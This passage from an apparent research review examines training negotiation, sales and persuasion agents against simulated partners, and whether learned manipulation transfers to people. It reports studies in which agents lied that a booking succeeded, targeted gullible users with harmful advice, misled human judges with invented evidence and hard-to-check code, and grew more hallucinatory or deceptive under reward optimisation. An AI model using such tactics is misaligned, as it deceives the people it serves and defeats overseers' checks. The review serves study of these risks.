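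The researchers then used these two agents as fixed partners to train four more, one for each combination of score and partner. If a conversation reached 20 messages, it counted as a walkaway and both sides got zero. Because the selfish partner seldom compromised, this rule gave an agent training against it a reason to compromise.

Each of the six agents negotiated with nearly 100 people, and each person took part only once. The averages below count a walkaway as zero points.

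| Agent's score | Training partner | People's points | Agent's points | Walkaways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Imitation model | 4.70 | 5.58 | 19.8% |
| Selfish | Fair agent | 4.59 | 5.20 | 24.4% |
| Selfish | Selfish agent | 6.18 | 5.90 | 9.7% |
| Fair | Imitation model | 5.72 | 5.99 | 5.2% |
| Fair | Fair agent | 5.87 | 6.04 | 6.0% |
| Fair | Selfish agent | 5.59 | 5.80 | 5.2% |

Training a selfish agent with a selfish partner instead of the imitation model halved its walkaway rate, from about 19 in 96 conversations to about 10 in 103. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in twenty. People also scored about 1.5 points more with the agent trained with the selfish partner, and they liked it better than the other two selfish agents.

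The agent trained with the stubborn partner gained little, if anything, for itself. It closed more deals than the agent trained with the imitation model but earned slightly less per deal (6.54 points against 6.96). The six agents' average points did not differ significantly. A developer who cared only about the agent's own points would have no clear reason to prefer the stubborn partner.

One published dialogue shows how the agent could compromise. A person wanted the only book, which was worth 10 points to them and 2 to the agent. The agent first asked for the book and the ball, then settled for the ball and two of the three hats. It scored 7 and the person scored 10. The agent could also have had the third hat, which was worth nothing to the person.

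Changing how the agents were scored reduced walkaways at least as much as changing their training partner. The fair agents lost only 5% to 6% of their deals, whichever partner they had trained with. The partner did matter for agents scored only on their own points. They did worst after training with the soft, fair partner, perhaps because that partner was easy to exploit.

The experiment also had only one agent for each combination, so some of the differences may come from luck in training. Another limit is that a stubborn partner resists honest and dishonest demands alike. An agent can learn from it that holding out worsens its results, but not that people resent lies.

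### Two copies that learn together

The selfish partner was stubborn, but it did not change during training. *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (Liao, Tomlin and Klein, 2024) used self-play, so both partners learned. Two copies of GPT-3.5 played 500 games of dividing items, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on each side's records from games where that side scored above average. Two copies of the new model then played another 500 games, and the cycle repeated for up to ten rounds.

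The team hired 60 people to play a total of 1,175 games against various versions of the model. People earned 20 cents per point, so leaving without a deal cost them money. The model's average score rose from 0.4 to 5.8 with its own copy and from 0.8 to 4.9 with people, so the gain with people was about 76% as large.

The model had mostly learned to complete the game. Before training, it invented items, contradicted its own offers and reached a deal in only 13.3% of its games with people. After ten rounds of training, that share rose to 76.5%. In the games with people that ended in a deal, its score did not rise with further rounds and was roughly 6 points both before and after training.

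Training also made the model's messages more accurate. GPT-4 checked the self-play games for false claims about an item's value, impossible proposals and proposals that broke an agreement, and the share of messages with any of these problems fell from 27% to 6%. Self-play therefore doesn't always teach a model to say false things, although this count doesn't separate lies from mistakes.

The result changed when the researchers made the game strictly competitive by subtracting the other side's points from the model's score. The copies got better at reaching agreements with each other, but no version improved against GPT-4. In early trials with people, even the best version routinely failed to reach a deal, so the researchers did not run the full human test.

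They also tried two ways of preparing GPT-3.5 before self-play, using either 300 games between people or a similar number played by GPT-4. This table shows the average scores in the original version of the game, in which each side keeps its own points:

| Rounds of self-play | Human games: with own copy | Human games: with people | GPT-4 games: with own copy | GPT-4 games: with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
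| 0 | 5.3 | 4.8 | 5.5 | 4.2 |
| 1 | 6.0 | 5.3 | 5.5 | 4.7 |
| 2 | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| 3 | 6.1 | 5.5 | 5.6 | 3.6 |

In the third round, the score of the model that began with GPT-4's games fell by 2.2 points with people but only 0.2 with its own copy. A developer who tested it only in self-play would have missed the drop with people. The model that began with human games held up better. Training on human text may have helped, and the makers of Cicero, an agent for the board game Diplomacy, also used such text to keep its play close to that of people. But the 1,175 games were spread across many versions of the model, so a few unlucky games could have produced much of the drop with people.

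### Two models with separate goals

A seller and a customer want different things, so copying one model into both roles is not always suitable. Wang and colleagues, most of whose experiments concern telephone sales of cars, train two separate models side by side. The sales agent has to get the customer's permission to contact them on WeChat, a Chinese messaging service. The training works like this:

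1. Both models start from versions fine-tuned for the task, using about 50,000 transcripts of real sales calls.
2. The two models hold several calls for each of 3,000 invented customer profiles. The profile gives the customer a budget, a personality and concerns that the sales agent can't see.
3. DeepSeek V4 Pro, another language model, gives each side its own score for the call, the sales agent's mostly for the outcome and the customer's for realism.
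4. The algorithm compares each side's score only with that side's scores in other calls for the same profile. It then adjusts each model using only the words that model produced.
5. The customer model learns more slowly, with half as many updates and a tenth of the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment.
6. In 30% of cases, one side faces an older version of the other, so that it does not adapt only to the latest one.

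When the team removed the last two precautions, the sales agent's reward collapsed after about 25 rounds of training and its messages became repetitive templates. When the two models shared a reward instead of being scored separately, they learned behaviors that raised it without making the agent better at selling. The agent then won over only 38.0% of test customers in at least one of three calls, compared with 89.6% for the full method.

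During normal training, the agent's success with a fixed customer model first rose and then fell as the partner it was training with changed. Someone who tracked only the results with the fixed customer would have wrongly concluded that training was going badly. In *LOGIGEN*, the training partner itself was fixed, and the agent's results with it made training look more successful than it was.

### Sales calls with an unfamiliar customer

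For the final test, GPT-5.5 played 500 new customers and received three calls from each agent. Wang and colleagues report how many customers agreed at least once, twice or three times, from which one can work out the success rate per call. These are the results for the larger agents, which have 9 billion parameters:

| Customer during reinforcement learning | Successful calls in the test |
|---|---|
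| None (fine-tuning only) | 29.9% |
| Fixed Qwen model, fine-tuned on sales calls | 42.9% |
| Fixed DeepSeek V4 Pro, following instructions | 52.9% |
| One of three fixed models, chosen at random | 31.5% |
| Model that also learns | 58.9% |

The customer that also learned was the best training partner, six percentage points ahead of the best fixed one. The statistical tests account for chance differences between customers but not between training runs.

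Among the fixed customers, DeepSeek, which only followed instructions, prepared the larger agent better than the model fine-tuned on real calls did. The fine-tuned model prepared the smaller agents, with 4 billion parameters, better. GPT-5.5 played the test customers, also from instructions, so the test may have favoured agents used to that kind of partner. With real customers, the fine-tuned model might have prepared the larger agent better too.

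Reinforcement learning also made the larger agents less truthful. GPT-5.5 compared their claims with the information they had about the customer and the car. The hallucination rate, a measure of invented claims, rose from 2.5% before reinforcement learning to 8.5% for the agent whose partner also learned, and to between 8.5% and 13.5% for those with fixed partners. Among the smaller agents, the one with the learning partner had the highest rate, 28.6%. A partner that learns may stop falling for a trick, but it can't easily object to a false mileage or price it can't check.

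The test used only simulated customers. GPT-5.5 adjusted each customer's willingness, trust and patience by fixed rules. For example, an invented deadline or a false "lowest price" reduced trust by 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. An agent could do well by using tactics the rules reward, even if people would react differently. Two human annotators read 200 of the calls, and each one's judgment of whether the customer had consented matched the program's record in 92% of them. That agreement doesn't show that a real person would have consented in the same call.

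Tests with people are feasible. In *PieArena* (2026), students negotiated with language models as part of a course, and 92.1% of the 89 sessions in one exercise ended in a deal. But the study compared a basic model with one that had extra support, not agents trained with different partners.

### Dividing items with unfamiliar models

Wang and colleagues also trained agents on the game of books, hats and balls, where fixed rules determine the score instead of a language model. The table shows how often the larger agents reached a deal in 1,000 test scenarios. The models did not learn during these tests, and none of the agents had trained against GLM-5.2.

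| Training partner | With that partner | With DeepSeek V4 Pro | With GLM-5.2 | With its own copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed Qwen model | 89.7% | 59.6% | 79.4% | 56.3% |
| Fixed DeepSeek V4 Pro | 86.4% | 86.4% | 88.4% | 46.2% |
| Learning partner (first agent of the pair) | 97.4% | 98.4% | 94.8% | 71.9% |
| Learning partner (second agent of the pair) | 97.4% | 92.7% | 92.9% | 70.6% |

The agent trained with Qwen shows the largest static-counterpart mismatch. When it negotiated with DeepSeek instead, its deal rate fell by 30 percentage points. The deals it did reach gave it, on average, 32% of what all the items together were worth to it, down from 76% with Qwen. Counting failed negotiations as zero, its average fell from 68% to 19%.

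Some of that drop must come from DeepSeek being a tougher partner. The researchers give no scores for the untrained agent in this game, so we can't calculate what share of the gain carried over. But against GLM-5.2, which neither agent had met, the Qwen-trained agent averaged only 29% of the items' value, while the DeepSeek-trained agent averaged 52%.

Training with a fixed partner does not always produce a large mismatch. The agent trained with DeepSeek reached slightly more deals with GLM-5.2 than with DeepSeek, and its average value was almost the same, at 52% and 53%. A fixed partner that bargains well may therefore teach skills that are useful with other partners. However, the smaller DeepSeek-trained agent's deal rate fell from 56.7% with DeepSeek to 40.6% with GLM-5.2.

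Training with a learning partner gave the best results with both unfamiliar models. With GLM-5.2, the two agents averaged 56% and 63% of the items' value, so their high deal rate did not come from large concessions.

### What a poor result with one's own copy means

The DeepSeek-trained agent reached a deal with a copy of itself only 46.2% of the time. Wang and colleagues take such low deal rates as evidence that the agent had learned to exploit its training partner. But the same agent did well with GLM-5.2, which it had not encountered before, so its skill was not limited to negotiating with DeepSeek.

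A simpler explanation is that two hard bargainers keep each other from reaching a deal. Chawla and colleagues saw this when they paired two copies of the selfish agent trained on the imitation model, and both kept repeating their demands. The DeepSeek-trained agent's deals with its copy were worth an average of 66% of the maximum to each side, which suggests that neither copy accepted poor offers. The game's rules may also contribute, since a deal counts only if both sides confirm exactly the same division.

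The agents trained with a learning partner had this problem too. They reached a deal with each other 97.4% of the time, but only about 71% with their own copies. Even DeepSeek, which had no training in the game, reached a deal less often with its copy (75.3%) than with GLM-5.2 (84.4%).

An agent's own copy is therefore best treated as another unfamiliar partner, and often a stubborn one. An agent that reaches few deals with its copy may also reach few with people who refuse to make concessions, but its low deal rate does little to predict how it will do with people who bargain differently.

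### Several partners at once

Training with several partners, an obvious remedy for the quirks of a single fixed one, failed in the telephone sales experiment. The agent trained with a random mix of DeepSeek, GLM-5.2 and a large Qwen model succeeded in 31.5% of its test calls, hardly more than before reinforcement learning and well below the agents trained with a single fixed partner.

Wang and colleagues suggest that lessons from the different customers interfered with one another, and conclude that variety can't replace a partner that learns. The agent may also have needed more practice, since it had only about 4,000 conversations with each customer. When Chawla and colleagues tried to train an agent with partners of different personalities, training became unstable. They thought the conversations might be too short for the agent to tell which kind of partner it had.

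In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, Tabacof and Joglekar (2026) report more encouraging results. They trained seller models of four sizes with a mixture of two fixed buyers, GPT-5.5 and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini, then tested the sellers with Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra, which had not been training partners. The sellers negotiated contracts with 7 to 10 terms and were scored from −0.3 for no deal to 1 for the best possible contract.

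With a suitable learning rate, training improved sellers of every size. The score of a seller with 12 billion parameters rose from 0.525 to 0.601 with the unfamiliar buyers, while Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.515 in the same negotiations. The gains were smaller on used-car sales, which training did not include, and most were too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

Training with the same two buyers could also produce a narrow skill. When the researchers trained their smallest seller at ten times the original learning rate, its average score rose, but it scored 0.175 higher with GPT-5.6-Terra than with Claude, compared with gaps of 0.032 to 0.079 for other versions of that seller. More than half of its messages began with "I appreciate", and 92% contained stray fragments of computer code. An average over both test buyers would have hidden how much the gain depended on a model from the same family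 as the training partners. But with only one test buyer from each company, one can't tell whether the family or the particular model made the difference.

The variety of partners therefore only partly determines how broad an agent's skill is, because the same mixture produced a broad skill at one learning rate and a narrow one at another. In *LOGIGEN*'s customer-service experiment, more random wording from a single model was enough to help an agent generalise.

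### Partners that learned from human text

Suh and colleagues made the clearest comparison that included a final test with people, although their agents were writing assistants and did not bargain. They trained the same small assistant with different simulated users and kept everything else constant. One simulated user was a language model playing the role of a user. The other was the same model after fine-tuning on people's messages in WildChat, a large collection of conversations with ChatGPT.

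The 283 participants wrote a blog post, a story or a personal statement. At each of at least five turns, they saw replies from two unnamed assistants and picked the better one. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned user beat the untrained assistant 58% of the time, with a margin of error of about four points, and beat the assistant trained with the role-playing user 57% of the time. The assistant trained with the role-playing user beat the untrained one only 51% of the time.

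Tests with simulated users gave a similar result. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned user kept about 94% of its gain when tested with the role-playing user, while the assistant trained with the role-playing user kept 60% when tested with the fine-tuned one. Testing an agent with a simulated user very different from the one it trained with can therefore show early on that it may do poorly with people.

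The team also tried to improve the role-playing user. They had it begin with a real person's first message, or gave it a personality such as an impatient one, and then measured how many items on a checklist each assistant's replies satisfied:

| Simulated user in training | Checklist items satisfied |
|---|---|
| None (untrained assistant) | 51.1% |
| Role-playing | 53.6% |
| Role-playing, real first message | 56.6% |
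| Role-playing, real first message and personality | 57.7% |
| Fine-tuned on human messages | 61.5% |

Replacing the role-playing model with a newer one more than twice its size brought no significant improvement, but a larger fine-tuned user raised the figure to 64.8%. The checklist tasks came from different conversations than the fine-tuning text but from the same collection, which may have favoured the fine-tuned users. The test with people did not have this problem.

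Training with role-playing users sometimes prepares an agent for people. *CollabLLM* (2025), which Suh and colleagues list among the projects that used a role-playing user, trained an assistant to ask useful questions over several turns. In a test with 201 people writing documents, satisfaction was 17.6% higher than with assistants trained in the usual way, and people finished about 10% faster. The assistant had learned to ask what the person wants, which helps with almost any user.

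*MIMESIS* also provides evidence for training on human data. Its simulated user learned partly from people's accounts of why they sent a message and how they reacted to the reply. It also practised difficult behaviour, such as gradually changing its requirements or refusing to clarify them. Agents trained with it did better than agents trained with GPT-5.5 when tested on nine unfamiliar simulated users. The result still needs to be tested with people.

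All of these tasks were cooperative. Someone who wants a good blog post gains when the assistant does well, and has no reason to hide a maximum price or to doubt what the assistant says.

Even a simulated partner trained on text from human bargaining doesn't always prepare an agent for people. Lewis and colleagues trained their agent against a model that had learned from such text, but the agent made demands that few people in those dialogues had faced. The partner's training text would also need to show how people respond to the agent's own tactics, which probably means collecting new conversations as those tactics develop.

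### Partners who can go elsewhere

Training with a realistic partner can still omit an important part of the situation, such as competition from rivals. The tournament in *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* simulated a freight market with nine carriers and nine shippers, all programs. Each shipper bargained with every carrier at once, and a matching procedure then decided who worked with whom. Shippers favoured the cheapest deal they had agreed, so a carrier could settle on a price and still lose the job to a rival.

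One carrier agent was trained by reinforcement learning in isolated negotiations, with a reward that depended on the closing price. It practised with five different programs chosen at random, but never had to compete with other carriers. It found a match 62% of the time in the balanced market, but only 16% of the time when there were seven shippers for nine carriers.

The carrier had apparently learned to hold out for high prices. In the market with too few shippers, it earned about $255 above the reference price per match, but it failed to match so often that it averaged only $41 per negotiation. Holding out worked much better when carriers were scarce and shippers had fewer good alternatives. The carrier was then matched 84% of the time and earned $142 on average, more than any of its rivals.

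A second carrier trained with one or two rivals and lost points when a rival took its job. It found a match at least 92% of the time in every market, but it accepted low prices. With too few shippers, it averaged only $36, about the same as the carrier that usually failed to find a match. The researchers blame its training, in which it handled only one negotiation at a time and so never learned to ask for more when its other negotiations were going well.

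Training with rivals may not explain this carrier's high match rate. Two untrained carriers that followed hand-written rules had about the same match rate. A third program, which searched for good offers but did not learn, fell from 69% to 23% in the same market as the first carrier.

People often have other options too. A car buyer can get a price from another dealer, whereas the players dividing books, hats and balls got nothing unless they reached a deal with each other. An agent trained only with partners who have no other option can't learn how much a person with a second offer will put up with.

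## Does manipulation learned in training deceive people?

No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have directly tested whether manipulation learned in training deceives people. To do so, researchers would have to train an agent against a simulated partner until it learned manipulative tactics, then have the trained and untrained versions negotiate with people. They would also have to find out whether people believed the agent's false claims, because training can improve an agent in many other ways.

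The experiments that come closest to testing whether learned manipulation deceives people are older ones. In Efstathiou's experiment, students did about as well against the manipulative trading agents as against the plain ones, but the tests were too small to detect a modest effect. The Facebook agents feigned interest in items that were worthless to them, but nobody measured how often that worked. Later studies each leave out at least one of negotiation, human participants and training, all of which a full test needs.

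### Cicero's negotiations with people

Cicero, which Meta presented in 2022, plays Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe. Players negotiate in private and then reveal their moves at the same time, and they don't have to keep their promises. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) explains that players need allies to get ahead but play to win alone, so the game calls for both persuasion and betrayal.

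Cicero learned its strategy partly by playing against copies of itself and being rewarded for success in the game. That alone could have taught it moves that make sense only to another copy. To prevent this, Meta's team trained a model on records of human games to predict what people would do. In choosing moves, Cicero weighed the expected benefit against a penalty for moves that a person would be unlikely to make. Its language model learned from human players' messages and wrote each message to fit the moves Cicero was planning at that moment. Cicero could still break a promise by changing its plan afterwards.

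Training on human data keeps an agent's play familiar to people, but it does not make the agent honest. People lie in Diplomacy, so a model that imitates their messages can learn to lie. Tying Cicero's messages to its actual plans was a separate decision that probably did more to limit lying.

In 40 anonymous online games, Cicero scored more than twice the average of its human opponents. That result does not show how much its messages contributed and how much its moves did. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* tried to separate the two by comparing the moves players discussed in their messages with the moves they first intended and finally ordered. A player who promises one move while intending another has probably lied. In about two dozen games with people, Cicero usually won but had difficulty deceiving and persuading them. The researchers conclude that it relied on strategy. This is evidence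 that an agent can beat people in a negotiation game without being good at manipulation.

People who play such games also expect some dishonesty. In *Cooperate to Compete* (2026), a study of people and language models playing a newer conquest game, human players kept 65.4% of their deals and the standard AI agents kept 70.2%. Agents set to negotiate aggressively deceived more often. Someone who breaks about a third of their own deals is probably wary of other players' promises, but a customer on a shopping website may be less so.

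### Sales pitches for simulated and real customers

Among recent studies, *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) comes closest to the full test, although its models wrote sales pitches and did not negotiate. El and Zou told two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to stay true to the descriptions of electronics sold on Amazon. For each product, a model wrote two pitches. Twenty simulated customers, all played by GPT-4o-mini, each commented on both pitches and chose one.

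The researchers then fine-tuned the model on the pitch most customers had chosen. In one version, the model also learned to predict the customers' comments, which could teach it why a pitch had succeeded. Each customer had a short biography. Two of the published examples describe Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a bitter actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*.

After the second kind of training, simulated customers preferred the Llama model's pitch to its untrained version's in 55.9% of contests. El and Zou then showed people 49 pairs of pitches from the same two models. The 38 participants who passed the attention checks preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%. Practically the whole gain carried over from simulated customers to people.

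The statistical test overstates the figure's certainty. It treats the 925 choices as independent, which implies a margin of error of about three points either way. But each person made about 24 choices, and about 19 people judged each pair, so a few unusually good or bad pitches could have shifted the total.

False claims are also unlikely to have produced the gain. A language model acting as judge flagged 2.28% of the untrained model's pitches for misrepresentation and 2.60% of the trained model's. El and Zou report this as a 14% rise, which is correct in relative terms. They ran the judge three times, and in two of the runs both models had the same rate, 2.54%.

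Unless the judge missed many false claims, most of the trained model's 6.2-point gain in share must have come from something else, perhaps a livelier style. The judge flagged 2.60% of pitches. If people had chosen all of those instead of half, the model's share would have risen by only 1.3 percentage points.

The judge may have missed some deceptive pitches. It was instructed to assess whether a pitch supported unfair or deceptive business practices, but not to check each detail against the product description. One trained model described a watch case as soft, flexible silicone, a material the description never mentions. However, the judge agreed with human annotators on 18 of 20 sampled pitches.

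El and Zou also trained the models to write campaign statements for simulated voters. When the voters had biographies, statements with invented numbers became 25% more common on average. When the researchers described the voters only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city, the average increase was zero. The models gained simulated votes in both cases, but no people judged the statements. Whether training teaches a model to make things up can therefore depend on details of the simulation that have little to do with real voters.

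The gap between simulated and human customers may not matter for some uses. El and Zou point out that shoppers may soon let AI assistants buy for them. A seller trained against simulated customers would then meet much the same kind of customer in use.

### Wrong answers that look right

An earlier experiment provides better evidence that training can teach a model to mislead people. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models to answer questions about long texts and to write programs. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually relies on a reward model that predicts how people would rate an answer, because paying people to rate every answer would cost too much.

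For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on the general preferences of chatbot users. For the programs, they rewarded a program if it passed the two simplest tests for its problem. They chose this rule after noticing that people checked programs with an average of 2.4 simple tests.

They then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students who could program. These people judged answers from the models before and after training, without knowing which was which. The readers had three minutes per answer and the students ten, and both earned more for correct verdicts. The models' answers hardly became more accurate, but people approved more of them. The table shows how often people accepted a wrong answer, using only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training:

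| Training signal | Accepted before training | Accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model based on judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reward model based on chatbot users' preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Before training, the models often defended wrong answers with irrelevant quotations or contradicted themselves. Afterwards, they invented more plausible evidence and argued more consistently. The trained programming model wrote tangled, hard-to-read code, so the students had to rely on their own tests. Some of its faulty programs passed all of those tests, even though the model had never seen them.

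Nobody had asked the models to mislead anyone. In a further comparison, models that the researchers trained on the true answers misled people far less often when they were wrong, which suggests that the flaw was in the training signal.

The programming result is especially relevant to simulated partners because a rule based on two tests, a very crude imitation of a person, rewarded a tactic that also worked on people. The tactic worked because people checked the programs in much the same way as the rule did. The rule's verdicts correlated with a person's at 0.59, almost as closely as two people's verdicts did with each other (0.63).

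But a buyer is in a different position from these judges, who received one finished answer and could not question the model about it. The judges also had no reason to think the model would gain by misleading them, whereas a buyer knows that the seller wants a higher price.

### Learning from people's reactions

Developers can also learn from people directly instead of using a simulated partner. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments that did this, with a total of 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Language models tried to change participants' minds about political issues, and participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

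The team fine-tuned GPT-4o on 56,283 of these conversations to predict how much a reply would change a person's view. In later conversations, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies each turn and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. The Facebook agents had planned their messages in a similar way, but their predictions came from a model of how people bargain with one another rather than from people's reactions to an AI trying to persuade them.

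The method worked on new participants. It made two freely available Llama models 2.32 points more persuasive than the same models without it. The smaller one went from shifting opinions by about 6 points to about 9. The team also tried fine-tuning the models on the 9,000 or so most successful conversations. In a third comparison, they told the larger Llama model to use made-up information:

| Change to the model | Effect on persuasion, in points | Effect on share of accurate claims, in percentage points |
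|---|---|---|
| Choosing replies by predicted effect | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Imitating successful conversations | +0.26 (could be chance) | +4.89 |
| Telling it to make up information | −0.73 (could be chance) | −2.51 |

As in the bargaining experiments where training for profit lowered honesty scores, the model in the first row does better at its task and says more that is untrue. But the false claims seem to be a by-product of giving more information rather than the reason the model was more persuasive. Models were more persuasive when they made more factual claims, accurate or not, and choosing replies by predicted effect added about one claim per conversation. Once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims, they found no sign that inaccurate ones made a conversation more persuasive.

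The third row is a direct but weak test of whether lies persuade. Telling the model to make things up raised its share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, which may be too little to show an effect.

The method had less effect on models that their developers had already trained extensively. In the second experiment, it made no difference to GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. In the third, it added 0.8 points for a group that included Grok-3. The team suggests that such models' replies vary less, leaving fewer good alternatives to choose from.

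The participants also had little to lose by changing their minds about a policy, whereas a buyer who believes a false final offer overpays.

### Agents that single out the credulous

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what happens when only a few partners are gullible. Without any human participants, they trained Llama-3-8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, played mostly by the same model.

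In one task, a user asks the agent to book a ticket, but the booking software returns an error that the user can't see. Users tended to give a thumbs-down when the agent admitted the error. Over several rounds of training, the agent learned to say that the booking had succeeded. The researchers then had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. The agent stopped lying about the booking, but it began to talk users out of their trips, for example by bringing up the weather at the destination.

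In another task, the agent acted as a therapist. Some users gave a thumbs-up when it supported harmful behaviour, such as taking drugs, while others rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of users rewarded support for harmful behaviour, the agent learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encourage them, while still giving the other 98% appropriate advice. It scored no differently from the untrained model on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

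A sales agent could similarly learn to lie only to customers who sound trusting. Its average results with people might then look normal. To detect the tactic, testers would have to include enough trusting customers and report their results separately.

The experiment shows that a model can learn during training to identify credulous users. It can't show how common such users are, because the researchers decided in advance which simulated users would reward harmful advice. Williams and colleagues argue that a model could learn to target these users even if only a small minority of real users reward harmful advice. They did not test this on people because repeatedly releasing such a model and collecting feedback would have been expensive and ethically questionable.

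Later studies have found similar behaviour in bargaining agents. In *EvoEmo* (2025), sellers were optimised only for price against simulated buyers and came to use psychological pressure and mild deception. The paper suggests that such tactics are easier to find through optimisation than other ways of raising the price. Miceli-Barone and colleagues saw honesty scores fall even though their training penalised agents for moving too far from the original model. This penalty keeps an agent's language close to the original model's, which does not make the agent honest if that model already misleads its partners.

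### Agents with instructions to manipulate

The clearest demonstrations that AI can manipulate people use models that were not trained to do so. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave GPT-4o written instructions and had it advise 233 people. Participants chose either among products, such as fitness trackers or weight-loss medication, or among ways to deal with a personal problem, such as criticism at work.

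Each choice had one good option and three harmful ones. The harmful products were one that did not exist, one that was over budget and one with a low initial price but expensive subscription fees. Participants rated all four options before and after talking with the assistant for at least ten turns.

The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three assistants. The first had instructions to give unbiased help. The second had instructions to pursue a hidden goal, with 100 points for steering the person to a particular harmful option, 50 for another harmful option and none for the good one. The third had the same goal and a list of manipulation tactics from psychology. The points appeared only in the instructions, and the model did not learn from them.

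The latest version of the paper gives the effects as odds ratios of 5.24 to 7.96. An odds ratio of 5 means that the odds of a harmful shift (the number of people who shifted divided by the number who did not) were five times as high as with the neutral assistant. An earlier version gives the percentages of cases in which people switched to a harmful option:

| Type of choice | Neutral assistant | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and list of tactics |
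|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Personal problems | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |

The abstract of that earlier version has 35.8% and 62.3% for the first two product figures, but the gap is large either way.

Giving GPT-4o the list of tactics made no clear difference to how often people switched, so it evidently didn't need the list. In the product conversations, the assistant with the list relied mostly on making people feel good and diverting their attention. Only 3.9% of its replies used fabricated information, and 3.0% created a sense of urgency.

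Most participants found the manipulative assistants helpful. They had come for advice and had little reason to suspect that the assistant was steering them toward bad choices. The choices were also hypothetical, and Sabour and colleagues call their findings preliminary.

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger study at Google DeepMind, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, with nine experiments and 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Gemini 3 Pro tried to influence participants' views on a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. Participants could then give up part of a small cash bonus to act on their decision, for example by investing it. A comparison group read one-sided information cards instead of talking to the model.

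One version of the model was told to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt. Another had the same hidden goal but was not told to manipulate, and was told not to deceive. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the first version's replies contained a manipulative tactic, compared with 8.8% of the second's. Both versions changed more people's views than the cards did, but the difference between the two versions was not statistically significant.

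The results differed by topic. On investments, the manipulative version of the model more often strengthened views people already held, but it was no better at changing their minds or getting them to invest their bonus. On supplements, it changed more people's minds than the other version or the cards did.

### Why people's susceptibility is not enough

These experiments show that AI can manipulate people, but not that tactics learned from a simulated partner will. Suppose flattery works only on people, and a fake deadline works only on a simulated buyer. An agent instructed to manipulate people may try both, and the flattery will work. An agent trained with the simulated buyer will learn to use the deadline and may stop using flattery because it brings no reward, which would make the agent worse at manipulating people.

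Whether manipulation learned in training deceives people depends on how far people share the simulated partners' weaknesses, and language models do not imitate people's responses to persuasion very well. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) recorded how people's beliefs changed from message to message and compared these changes with those in simulated listeners. Language models that were only playing a role scored 64 for likeness to people, against a human reference score of 80. A simulated listener that kept an explicit record of its beliefs and updated it by the rules of probability scored 81. That listener might make a better training partner, but it may not believe the same lies as people even if its beliefs change in a similar overall pattern.

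*Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) trains an agent to persuade a simulated listener. After each message, a program examines the listener model to estimate how far its beliefs have moved, and rewards the agent accordingly. The agent's skill carried over to listener models it had not been trained with, but those models may share weaknesses that people lack.

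Models can also behave differently with simulated people than with real ones. Akbulut and colleagues found that Gemini used manipulative tactics more often in policy conversations with simulated participants than in those with people. The team attributes this to differences in how real and simulated participants converse. A developer relying on the simulated conversations would have overestimated how often the model manipulates people.

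People's responses also vary by country. In the same study, participants in India differed significantly from those in the United Kingdom or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. An agent trained against a simulated partner that reacted exactly as British customers do could still learn tactics that fail in India, or fail to learn the ones that work there.

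## When do people distrust an AI negotiator or walk away?

People sometimes refuse a deal that would leave them better off than no deal. They may find the split unfair or resent hearing the same demand repeatedly. They may doubt a seller's claim about its lowest price and expect to pay less if they hold out. A buyer may also want to avoid a reputation for accepting poor prices, which could lead to equally poor offers next time. An agent can learn to allow for these reactions only if its simulated partner also reacts this way.

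### Turning down 2 points out of 10

Economists often study fairness with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. In the usual version, a refusal leaves both with nothing. In a single round, a responder who cares only about money should accept any offer, but people tend to refuse offers that seem unfair, according to *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models* (2023). Baratgin, Beaunay and Jacquet (2022) reported in *A Selfish Chatbot Still Does not Win in the Ultimatum Game* that a selfish chatbot does not win the game either.

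In 1999, the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a formula for this behaviour. For two players, it is

value of a deal = own points − α × (points by which the other player is ahead) − β × (points by which one is ahead oneself)

At least one of the two differences is always zero. α measures how much a person dislikes getting less than the other player, and β measures how much they dislike getting more. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is no larger than α.

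Suppose the proposer offers 2 points out of 10 and keeps 8, and the responder's α is 0.5. Accepting would leave the responder 6 points behind, so the deal is worth 2 − 0.5 × 6 = −1 to them. Refusing leaves both players with nothing, which is worth 0, so the responder refuses. An offer of 3 points would be worth 3 − 0.5 × 4 = 1, and the responder would accept it. A responder with an α below one third would also accept the offer of 2 points.

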